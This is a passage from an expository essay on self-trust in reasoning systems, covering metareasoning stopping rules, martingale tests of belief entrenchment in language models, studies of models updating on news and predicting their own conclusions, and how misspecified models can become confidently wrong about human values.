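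A system with a good model can also calculate an upper limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. Suppose an option has a 60% chance of success, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the alternative is a sure 0.5. Choosing now is worth 0.6. Choosing with perfect foresight would be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so perfect information is worth 0.2. If each simulation subtracts 0.0005, the best policy runs at most 400 simulations on average. A particular decision can take more, and in some problems the number has no upper limit, because the results can keep cancelling out.

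Thinking about a less uncertain option is sometimes more useful than thinking about the most uncertain one. In another of their examples, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The reasoner can, with some effort, find out the value of either. If these are the only options, it should look at A, because A might be worth more than B's average of 1. Looking only at B couldn't change the decision, since even at 0.25 B would be better than A's average of zero. If there is also an option C worth exactly 1, looking at B becomes the better choice, because the reasoner can switch to C if B is worth only 0.25.

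### Looking only one step ahead

Finding the best sequence of computations can take more computing than solving the original problem. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald simplify this task by having a program evaluate each step of a search as if it were the last one before acting. They call this the single-step assumption.

The Beta(6, 4) example shows how looking only one step ahead can make a system stop too early. Suppose the alternative is again worth a sure 0.5. One more simulation will move the estimate for the uncertain option from 0.60 to either 0.64 or 0.55. Both are above 0.5, so no single result can change the decision, and the system will stop. But ten more simulations have a 13% chance of moving the estimate below 0.5. Averaged over all outcomes, being able to switch in those cases is worth about 0.010, twice the 0.005 lost by running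 ten simulations at 0.0005 each.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the single-step rule recommends more thinking, so does the best policy, but the rule often stops too early. When they tested it on problems with 25 options, it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so reducing the penalty for each simulation hardly helped.

Their alternative, the "blinkered" policy, considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. It would correctly value the ten simulations above, and it did better than every other policy in their test. However, it requires that computations about one option give no information about the others.

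Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer positions. The assumption may be good enough for choosing what to think about next, but it seems much less suitable for forecasting later certainty. A system that predicts only the effect of its next few sentences of reasoning may find that they rarely change its conclusion, and wrongly infer that its belief has settled.

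### Simulating the updates

A language model halfway through an argument, or a system reading ten thousand free-text comments, has no exact model of what it will conclude. One way to estimate its later credences is to sample possible evidence from its own predictions, update on each sample and record the resulting credences. This requires realistic samples and an update that takes little enough computation to repeat many times.

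Active preference learning uses such forecasts to decide what to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which output people will prefer. Because comparisons are expensive, it helps to choose informative ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists several common criteria. One is the current variance of the difference in reward between the two outputs. Another is expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty on average. For example, a system that is 60% confident of a claim has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about it. If an answer will change its confidence to either 95% or 5%, 0.29 bits will remain in both cases, so the expected gain is 0.68 bits.

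Present variance and expected information gain can lead a system to choose different questions. Present variance measures only how much there is to learn, while expected information gain also depends on how much of that the answer will reveal. A system may be very uncertain which of two outputs is better, but if people would answer almost at random, asking them will teach it little.

Modern reward models are neural networks too large for exact updating. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track a network's uncertainty with an approximate method that updates after each answer. On standard control benchmarks, it was better calibrated than other Bayesian methods for neural networks and needed fewer comparisons. However, according to the statistical review, methods in this field often rely on local approximations whose quality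 researchers haven't fully studied.

It is also unclear how much a better reward model helps. The tests in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) mainly used a proxy for human annotators. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves bounds on the number of comparisons a reward model needs, but leaves open how the reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it.

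The direct way to simulate updates in a language model's own reasoning is to let the model finish the same argument several times. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) did this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They ran four new continuations from each of 379 points where the model already had the correct answer to a maths problem. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and the average loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points.

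The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original run later lost the answer, only 48% of the new continuations kept it, compared with 98% at the other points. So repeated continuations can reveal which answers are unstable. But each one takes as much computation as the thinking it is meant to predict, so this method is more useful for research than for deciding whether to keep thinking. Simulations also can't include an objection that the model would never generate.

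A model's current answer can be a poor guide to its later one. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was right only 32% of the time when they made it answer immediately, but 94% of the time when they let it continue, about the same as without the false correction.

### Using the record of past changes

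The system can use less computation by looking up how far its credences moved in similar cases. According to a reader's summary on CogSci Summaries, Russell and Wefald suggested collecting such statistics to estimate what a computation will do.

Suppose a system has assessed 200 earlier policies and was about 60% confident of majority approval after reading half of the comments on each. By the end, it was at least 90% sure of approval in 70 cases and at least 90% sure of disapproval in 40. If the new policy is similar, the system has a 55% chance of ending at least 90% sure one way or the other. The system doesn't need to understand why its credences moved, but it must have recorded them at the same stage each time.

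The main difficulty is choosing which cases count as similar. With 200 cases, the standard error of the 55% is about 3.5 percentage points. If only ten of them concerned parking, a forecast based on those ten would have a standard error of about 16 points. A record also goes out of date when developers retrain the system or people start commenting differently.

Another error comes from comparing different sets of cases at different stages. Researchers often plot a model's accuracy against the length of its reasoning, using only the problems it is still working on at each length. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, three of four answers are correct, and two of the correct ones finish early. Accuracy falls from 75% across all four problems to 50% across the remaining two, even though no answer has changed.

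The effect was large in their experiments. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished problems fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a model generates). When they followed the same problems over each interval, accuracy rose by a total of 20.0 points. But easier problems left the unfinished group, which lowered its accuracy by 24.4 points and more than offset this gain. A system that relied on the 4.4-point fall would conclude that further thinking made its answers worse.

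### Training a predictor

The system can also learn to recognise signs that its answer is about to change. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained language models to do this using the models' own finished reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning at up to 40 places and asked for an answer at each cut. They labelled an answer as stable if it agreed with every later answer, including the last. In one example about a pie chart, the model reached the correct answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens. It then changed to 106 and back to 107, so its answer was stable only from token 1,573.

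Brown and colleagues then trained the model to stop reasoning at stable points and continue at earlier ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, they used 1,000 recorded attempts at 50 problems. On a standard set of maths problems, training reduced token use by 40% and accuracy by 0.5 percentage points.

Length alone does not explain when the trained model tends to stop. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of equally long partial arguments that had both reached the correct answer, but only one of which would keep it. In about 70% of pairs, the trained model tended more strongly to stop on the argument that would keep the answer. The original model did no better than chance. This is useful but far from reliable, and it predicts only whether an answer will last, not the full distribution of later credences.

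The effect also varied between tasks. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 70.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but fell from 48.2% to 44.5% on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. Because a predictor learns from past examples, it can fail on unfamiliar questions, just as a record of past changes can, and its failures may be harder to detect.

To decide when to stop reasoning, a system needs to estimate both the chance that its current answer is correct and the chance that its final answer will be. Zhou and colleagues describe two lines of reasoning that each have a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being correct in the first and a 25% chance in the second, the model should stop the first and continue the second. The first case can arise because further reasoning can lead a language model to abandon a correct answer.

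Even perfect stopping would have improved accuracy only slightly in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. A rule that used the correct answers to stop each argument at the best point raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the smaller of their two main models and 2.5 for the larger. At least on these maths problems, predicting stability mainly saves computation.

Brown and colleagues deliberately trained the model to stop even when its stable answer was wrong, since the rest of the recorded reasoning wouldn't have corrected the mistake. In their training data, labels based on the known correct answers would have differed from the ones used at only 689 of 40,000 points. They could check this because maths problems have answer keys. For a question about what people value, a system could learn to predict when its opinion would stop changing without learning whether that opinion was right.

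## Do language models' beliefs move as self-trust requires?

A language model's answers can stabilize even if its later beliefs don't deserve trust, so it helps to look at how its beliefs change before then. Under the martingale property, a reasoner should not be able to predict from what it already knows whether its credence will rise or fall on average. Researchers can check for violations of this property by recording a model's credences as it works. They don't need to know the right answers, so they can also run this check on questions about values.

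### Two tests of movement

One test is a regression. Record a model's earlier and later credences on many questions, then fit the line

change in credence = slope × earlier credence + constant

Under the martingale property, the average change is zero whatever the earlier credence, so the slope and the constant should both be close to zero. A positive slope is a sign of belief entrenchment, a tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean. For example, if credences of 80% rise by 3 points on average and credences of 20% fall by 3, the slope is 0.06/0.60, or 0.1.

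The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin studied a different test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares how far a credence moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. If p₀ is the first credence and pₙ the last, then

E[(p₁ − p₀)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[pₙ(1 − pₙ)]

The left-hand side is the expected sum of the squared movements. The right-hand side is the expected fall in p(1 − p), which is the squared error a reasoner with credence p expects. For a single step, the martingale property makes both sides equal to E[p₁²] − p₀². Summing over steps gives the result for longer sequences.

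The system that is 60% confident of approval expects to end at either 95% or 5%, so its expected squared movement is 0.61 × 0.35² + 0.39 × 0.55². With unrounded probabilities this is 0.1925, the same as the fall in its expected error.

Suppose a system's credence goes from 60% to 80%, back to 60%, to 80% again and back to 60%. Its squared movements add up to 0.16, but its uncertainty has not fallen. This can happen by chance on one question, but if movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty on average, the system is overreacting. If a credence climbs from 60% to 100% in four equal steps, the squared movements add up to only 0.04, while uncertainty falls by 0.24. When that pattern is typical, each step is too small and the next one is predictable.

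A model that never changed its mind would pass both tests, because its beliefs wouldn't move and its uncertainty wouldn't fall. A coherent reasoner can also fail them, because the martingale property concerns the changes a reasoner expects, whereas these tests measure the changes that happen on some set of questions. If the reasoner starts with inaccurate beliefs about those questions, good evidence will correct them in a predictable direction.

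### Entrenchment in written reasoning

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied the regression to six models released between May 2024 and April 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The Martingale Score is the slope of the fitted line.

The models answered three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket
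- value-laden claims from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions they hold and invite counterarguments
- decisions about whether to accept a paper at an AI conference, given its abstract and reviews

Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It was given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to argue only for its existing belief. This makes 54 setups for chain of thought and 54 for debate, each with more than 100 questions. Because models often misstate their own confidence, a judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a credence after every step.

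With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The table also shows how many were positive and statistically significant.

| Questions | Mean score, chain of thought | Significantly positive, chain of thought | Significantly positive, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Value-laden | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

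The three negative scores all came from paper review when models were told to argue only for the existing belief. This is odd, because those instructions should have increased entrenchment. The published mean of 0.086 appears to count these three scores as positive. If they are counted as negative, the 18 scores average 0.057.

The scores describe a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can add up over many steps. If a model's initial probabilities for two questions differ by 10 percentage points and the same slope applies at every step, the gap after ten steps would be about 14 points with a slope of 0.037 and 27 points with a slope of 0.103.

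Instructions to think critically made little difference. The mean score was 0.072 with them, 0.075 with no instructions and 0.082 with instructions to argue for the existing belief. The choice of model mattered more. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the others. He and colleagues didn't study such models systematically, so their averages may not apply to newer reasoning models.

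Most debate results were not significant, but that doesn't mean debate removed the problem. On value-laden questions without special instructions, GPT-4o's score of 0.094 in debate was not significant, though it was higher than its significant score of 0.067 with chain of thought. In paper review, the debate scores averaged 0.143, also higher than those for chain of thought. The debate average was close to zero only in forecasting, at −0.010.

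### What else could produce a positive score

Random errors by the judge can't explain these results, because they lower the score. If the judge records an earlier credence 5 points too high, the recorded change will be 5 points too low. Suppose the true credences have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the judge's errors have one of 5 points and are independent from step to step. A true slope of 0.04 would then be measured as zero. Entrenchment could therefore have gone undetected in some of the debate results.

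Hindsight is a more serious problem because the judge receives all the steps at once, although it is told to base each credence only on the steps up to that point. Suppose a model starts at 50% on every question and moves to 70% or 30% equally often. A judge that has seen the endings might record the starting point as 54% when the model rises to 70% and 46% when it falls to 30%. The slope would then be positive even though the real changes were unpredictable.

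He and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against three other models and two people. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.88, although each person assessed only about 20 problems. But the other judges did the same task, so they could have had the same hindsight. The judge was also instructed to give its own assessment of the claim after each step, so the scores partly measure how GPT-4o responds to another model's argument.

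Even with perfect measurement, a positive score could arise because the model's first credences were too close to 50%, rather than because the model was entrenched. Suppose 70% of the claims that a model first puts at 60% are true, as are 30% of those it first puts at 40%. If its reasoning always revealed the truth, its credences would rise by 10 points on average in the first group and fall by 10 in the second. The slope would be 1, far higher than any in the study, even though the later credences would be perfect. The model should discount its later confidence if it is entrenched, but if its first credences were too close to 50%, they should have been closer to the later ones.

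Where the answers are known, accuracy can help distinguish timidity from entrenchment. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Among the chain-of-thought forecasting setups, a Martingale Score of zero was associated with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 with a Brier score above 0.25. This counts against the idea that the models were merely timid, since correcting a timid belief should improve forecasts. However, reasoning on average moved credences slightly closer to the truth.

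He and colleagues write that the two scores are correlated across all setups, but acknowledge in their limitations section that they didn't show this for paper review. They suggest acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. They also describe the link in forecasting as causal. That goes too far, because they compared setups that differ in model and instructions, and something else could affect both scores even with statistical controls. On the value-laden questions, where entrenchment looks worst, accuracy can't be checked, so timidity remains possible.

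### Answering the same question repeatedly

Work on this question began with simpler tasks. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models sequences of random numbers to continue. They found that the models violated the martingale property and concluded that such models don't in general learn by Bayesian updating.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model answered the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in view. Each answer is a random draw from the model's own probabilities, so it adds no information about the world. Seeing an answer may change those probabilities, but their average over the answers the model might have drawn should equal what they were before.

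For example, suppose a model gives option A a 60% probability, and drawing A would raise this to 70%. Then drawing another option must lower it to 45% on average, because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60. The test weights these outcomes by the model's own probabilities, so an underconfident first belief can't cause a failure. It also needs no judge, because the researchers can calculate each option's probability from the model's output.

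The experiments used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In the main example, which used Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the sequence with a few "seed" answers that the model had given separately to the plain question greatly reduced the drift.

However, the stable beliefs weren't always good ones. This table gives Llama's accuracy on three standard sets of questions:

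| | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering once | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds, after fine-tuning | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |

Without seeds, long runs of repeated answers gave much worse results than a single answer. A model that waited for its beliefs to stop drifting and then trusted them would have done badly. The unusual instruction to write a long list of single letters may be part of the cause.

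The fine-tuning in the last row trains the model's early predictions to match its later ones. Kim and colleagues prove that if the mismatch between the two, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ε, then the expected probability of any option drifts by at most √(ε/2). A mismatch of 0.02 therefore allows a drift of at most 10 percentage points.

Fine-tuning substantially reduced the drift, but its effect on calibration was mixed. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on AI2-ARC fell from 0.125 to 0.085 with five seeds but rose to 0.194 with one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound beliefs but doesn't guarantee them. Their training also resembles the special-casing that worried Christiano and colleagues, because a model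 can reduce the mismatch by repeating itself.

Repetition can produce false certainty in models that work with both images and text. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models reasoned and answered over several rounds, with all earlier rounds in view. After a single round, the probability of the chosen answer rose almost to 1, though the models weren't becoming more accurate. In the same paper, reasoning that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to end in higher confidence, even when that answer was wrong. A plausible mechanism for entrenchment is that a model treats its own earlier text as if it were further evidence.

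### Responding to news

A model that updates too little can pass both tests of movement, so researchers also need to check whether beliefs move enough when real evidence arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares models with human forecasters on Metaculus. Its test, EvolveCast, uses yes-or-no questions that at least 100 people had forecast. The researchers took a new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the preceding week, and kept the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

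The researchers tested three small reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and an ordinary counterpart of each. They measured each model's confidence without the news and then with it, and compared the difference with how much the human crowd's forecast changed over the same period.

The models' changes in confidence matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. The reasoning models did better than their counterparts, but only those with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached about 34% or 35%. All six models' confidence was further from the crowd's after the news than before. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too weakly to evidence.

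Their way of measuring confidence probably exaggerates the problem. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of two or three percentage points, but even the smallest change in the crowd's forecast counted as a movement. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities so that 50% stayed the same but 100% became 73%, which makes the sizes of the changes harder to compare. The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the chosen article.

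When the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd in 47% and 49% of cases. Both models often answered "not at all", so part of the improvement may reflect how often the crowd's forecast stayed the same. Still, these models seem better at recognising the direction of the evidence than at adjusting their confidence to it.

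More information didn't help. When the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model received every earlier article as well as the latest one, its agreement with the crowd fell from 34% to 30%. Giving the models the crowd's own forecast brought no measurable improvement either, although just copying that forecast would have matched the crowd closely.

These results don't contradict those of He and colleagues, who studied how beliefs change during a model's own reasoning, not in response to outside evidence. A model can give too much weight to its own arguments and too little to outside evidence. Its confidence would then rise without reflecting much new information.

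### Forecasts that reasoning hardly changes

In some cases, a model's forecast is largely settled before the model starts reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis had trained for forecasting. Several of the researchers work for Eternis, and the others work for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

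They compared the model's normal answers with answers it gave after they inserted an empty reasoning section to make it answer immediately. They collected ten answers of each kind per question. The last two rows of the table come from questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differ from the questions the model was trained on.

| Questions | Correlation of confidence with and without reasoning | Immediate answer matches the usual reasoned answer |
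|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

Confidence did not systematically rise or fall after reasoning, which is consistent with the martingale property. On the standard test set, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Some of the disagreement between answers given with and without reasoning is probably random, since a smaller model from the same family often gave different answers to the same question even when it reasoned every time.

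On two thirds of the questions, reasoning increased the probability the model assigned to the leading answer. This doesn't necessarily violate what self-trust requires, because a few large falls can balance many small rises. But when the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended at the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

How much reasoning helped depended on how certain the model was to begin with. Sarfati and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers:

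| Initial spread | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

The model was least accurate on the questions where it was least certain, and it still got almost nine in ten of them wrong after reasoning. The news articles in those prompts rarely contained the correct answer, so the model needed more evidence rather than more reasoning. When a system is deciding whether to keep studying, knowing that it lacks evidence is more useful than a general forecast that its confidence will stay about the same.

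An immediate answer takes 50 to 70 times less computation than a reasoned one, and it works as a forecast of the model's later confidence because reasoning changes so little on these questions. On maths problems, immediate answers can be a poor guide to reasoned ones, as they were in the false-correction test of Zhou and colleagues.

Stable confidence can also be inaccurate. Sarfati and colleagues found that when an 8-billion-parameter version of the forecaster reported 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it reported 75%, it was right 44% of the time. In Briggs's version of Reflection, the correction term D would be about 23 percentage points in the first case and 31 in the second. The model could predict exactly what confidence it would report and still have good reason not to adopt it.

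A classifier that read the 8-billion-parameter model's internal activity estimated the model's chance of being right with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. So the internal activity contained information about the model's reliability that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

The written reasoning was also incomplete. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompts. In 460 cases this moved the 8-billion-parameter model's forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of those cases the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. This is another problem for the Martingale Score, because its judge sees only the written reasoning.

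### Asking a model what it will conclude

All the studies so far compare a model's earlier and later beliefs without asking it to forecast anything about itself. Training a model to predict its own success comes closer to a self-forecast. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering.

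Suppose a model gets a problem right in six out of ten attempts. The training rewards it for saying 60% before each attempt. After each attempt, the training rewards it for stating a confidence as close as possible to 100% if that answer was right and to 0% if it was wrong. The earlier figure therefore forecasts success, not later confidence. But if both figures are perfectly calibrated, the earlier one equals the average of the later ones, as the martingale property requires.

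Finlay and colleagues don't reward the model for making the two figures agree, so any agreement would have to come from the figures' accuracy. This avoids the special-casing problem. On one set of maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 52.5% smaller with their method than with the best method that asks for confidence only once. But the training needs problems whose answers a program can check. The two figures also aren't credences in one fixed claim, because each concerns the answer the model gives on that attempt, which may change.

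Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did ask models to predict their own later conclusions. They used ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and kept only those on which three judge models disagreed substantially. For each dilemma, they obtained three sets of probabilities for the two actions:

- the model's choices after reasoning, averaged over ten runs
- its predictions, made without reasoning, of what it would eventually choose
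- its immediate choices, also made without reasoning

GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were, so it predicted its later opinion better than it would have by giving its current one. Across the whole benchmark, which includes other kinds of self-prediction, models also tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them. GPT 5.2 is the most capable model in any of these studies, and none of them tested a frontier model released in 2026.

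GPT 5.2's success appears to be a failure of self-trust. Suppose its immediate answers favour each action half the time, but it correctly predicts that after reasoning it will choose the first action 80% of the time. Under the martingale property, its immediate answers should already reflect the change it predicts.

Choices don't reveal exact credences, though. Someone who is 60% confident that one action is better, and cares only about picking the better one, should choose it every time. Reasoning could therefore make a model's choices more consistent without changing its average credence. To test the martingale property, researchers would have to ask the model how confident it expects to be, and then compare this with the confidence it reports later.

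It is also unclear whether GPT 5.2 was predicting its own choices. Being asked what it would eventually choose may just have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence for this in another model, Qwen3-32B. When asked for a prediction, it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and copying that pattern into its immediate answers produced about 24% of the difference between the two kinds of response. One could test this by asking GPT 5.2 for an immediate but careful answer, without mentioning any later choice. If those answers came as close to its reasoned choices as its predictions did, the predictions' accuracy wouldn't show that the model knows anything about its own future beliefs.

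## When is later confidence about human values worth trusting?

A model that could perfectly predict its later verdict on an ethical dilemma would still need a reason to think that verdict better than its present one. Questions about values have no agreed set of answers to check against, and people disagree about what would make an answer correct. So what self-trust can mean for a system depends on what it thinks would make an answer correct.

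### Present attitudes, reflection and open questions

Suppose the question is whether a city's residents want a new parking policy. This may just mean whether most of them would say yes if asked today, which is an empirical question. A system can survey people and update on their answers, and it can trust its later credence for the usual reason that it will have more evidence.

The claim needs a date, though. In the blog post *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz agrees with a commenter that van Fraassen's principle fails for claims whose truth can change. The commenter's example is a hurdler who runs over high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow he will believe that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but that gives him no reason to believe it today. The truth of "residents want the policy" can change too, so the system should forecast its later credence in a claim like "most residents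 wanted the policy on 1 March".

The question may instead be about what residents would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. This has a definite answer only if someone specifies the process of reflection, including which facts people learn and how long they deliberate. Suppose they write it as a program that simulates the deliberation and always halts with a yes or a no. The answer is then like a distant digit of pi, and the self-trust theorems for logical inductors apply to a sequence of such questions, one for each city. But the theorems only support trust in the inductor's later estimate of the program's output. Even running the program to completion can't show whether it is a good model of reflection.

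The question may also have no settled answer. Residents might reach different conclusions depending on which comments they read first, and perhaps no order is more correct than another. In that case, the theory the system assumes implies neither that residents want the policy nor that they don't.

Theorem 4.6.2 on logical inductors, called Non-Dogmatism, covers sentences like this. If the background theory doesn't prove a sentence, the inductor's credence in it converges to a number below 1. If the theory doesn't refute the sentence, the credence converges to a number above 0. The proof uses a trader with $1 to spend:

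1. When the price of the sentence falls below 50 cents, the trader spends 50 cents on it, which buys at least one share.
2. When the price falls below 25 cents, the trader spends another 25 cents and again gets at least one share.
3. It continues like this, spending half of what it has left each time.

The theory never refutes the sentence, so there is always a possible world in which every share pays $1. If the price converged to 0, the trader could keep buying shares without limit while risking only its original dollar. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price can't converge to 0. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that the price can't converge to 1, though the credence may equal 0 or 1 on particular days.

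A system should therefore not forecast certainty about a question that its background theory leaves open. It often can't tell whether a question is open, since no general procedure can determine whether a theory like Peano arithmetic settles a given sentence, but it can assign a probability to that possibility. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the question is open, and that its credence would then stay near 50%, it can't give more than a 70% chance to ending up nearly certain, however long it plans to think.

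The self-trust theorems apply to open questions too, since they don't require the theory to settle the sentences. The inductor still expects no net change in its credence. But its later credence can improve only by fitting better with its other beliefs, because the theory doesn't supply a right answer for it to get closer to.

### Values as estimates that thinking improves

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that preferences don't have to come from a formula that scores complete descriptions of the world. He opposes the view that a rational agent has a utility function that assigns a number to every way the physical universe could be, and that a computer could calculate this number to any desired precision.

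This rules out some simple preferences. Suppose you get 10 points if you ever press a certain button and lose 10 if you never do. If you never press it, no program can calculate your score from a day-by-day record of your endless future, because however many days it checks, you might still press the button later.

You can still estimate the score and revise the estimate as you go. Suppose you start by thinking there is a 50% chance you will never press the button, a 25% chance you will press it on day 1, 12.5% on day 2, and so on.

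| Days without pressing | Probability of never pressing | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | −3.3 |
| 2 | 80% | −6.0 |
| 3 | 89% | −7.8 |

These estimates have the martingale property. At the start, the estimate has a 25% chance of being 10 after the first day and a 75% chance of being −3.3, which averages to zero.

Demski suggests treating all values like this. An agent would have estimates of how good various things are, and could revise them in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit, as a logical inductor does with its credences. This seems closer to how people behave. Few people could score a complete description of the universe, but most have some idea of how good quieter streets would be, and they can refine that idea by thinking. Self-trust would then mean that the agent's present estimate of a policy's value is close to the estimate it expects to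 have later.

However, Demski points out that an agent like this may never reach the truth about questions that no program can settle. If putting off pressing the button has some benefit, the agent might keep believing that it will press it eventually and never do so, even though its beliefs stay coherent throughout. Similarly, a system could keep expecting to work out what people want and never manage it.

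A reviewer who published a critique under the post agrees that preferences should be about things people care about, such as human welfare, rather than particles. But the reviewer doubts that anyone needs preferences that a computer can't calculate, and objects that the post doesn't explain how observations should change the estimates. Applying the self-trust theorems here would also require a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, and the post doesn't offer one for human values.

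### Becoming certain of something false

Even on a simple question about present attitudes, a system can meet every formal condition for self-trust and still become certain of something false. This can happen when its model is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses it considers is true.

Suppose a system assumes that either 70% or 30% of residents favour the policy, and gives each possibility a credence of 50%. The true figure is 55%. Each answer in favour multiplies the odds of the 70% hypothesis by 0.7/0.3, which adds 0.847 to their natural logarithm. Each answer against subtracts the same amount. So the average change per answer is

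0.55 × 0.847 − 0.45 × 0.847 ≈ 0.085

This is small, but it accumulates.

| Answers | Number in favour, if typical | Log-odds of the 70% hypothesis | Credence that 70% are in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 1.7 | 84% |
| 40 | 22 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 100 | 55 | 8.5 | 99.98% |

After 100 answers, the system's conclusion still depends partly on luck. It has about a 54% chance of being more than 99.9% sure of the 70% figure, and about a 3% chance of being that sure of the 30% figure. After 1,000 answers, it will almost certainly be that sure of the 70% figure.

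If the true figure were exactly 50%, the log-odds would rise and fall with no overall trend. After 1,000 answers, the system would still have roughly a 78% chance of being over 99.9% sure of one figure or the other, and luck would determine which.

This system updates by conditioning and is certain that it will, so it obeys Reflection towards its later self. It expects from the start to become nearly certain and to be right. The theorems about trust compare its present beliefs with its later ones, and neither set includes the truth.

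Most residents do favour the policy here, so the mistake would be harmless if the policy needed only majority support. But suppose the city should adopt it only if at least two thirds of residents want it. The system would be nearly certain that this condition was met and would recommend adoption. A system that had started by treating every level of support as equally likely, and had received the same 100 answers, would put the probability of at least two-thirds support below 1%.

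The system could notice that something was wrong by checking whether its favoured hypothesis predicts the data well. If 70% of residents were in favour, a sample of 100 would contain 55 or fewer supporters only about once in a thousand times. Comparing the two hypotheses doesn't reveal the problem, because the 30% hypothesis fits even worse.

For questions about values, the missing hypothesis may be harder to think of than a number between 30% and 70%. For example, a model might assume that each resident has a stable opinion, when many would change their answer if the survey worded the question differently. More answers to the same wording would make the model more confident without revealing the problem.

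### Learning and being changed

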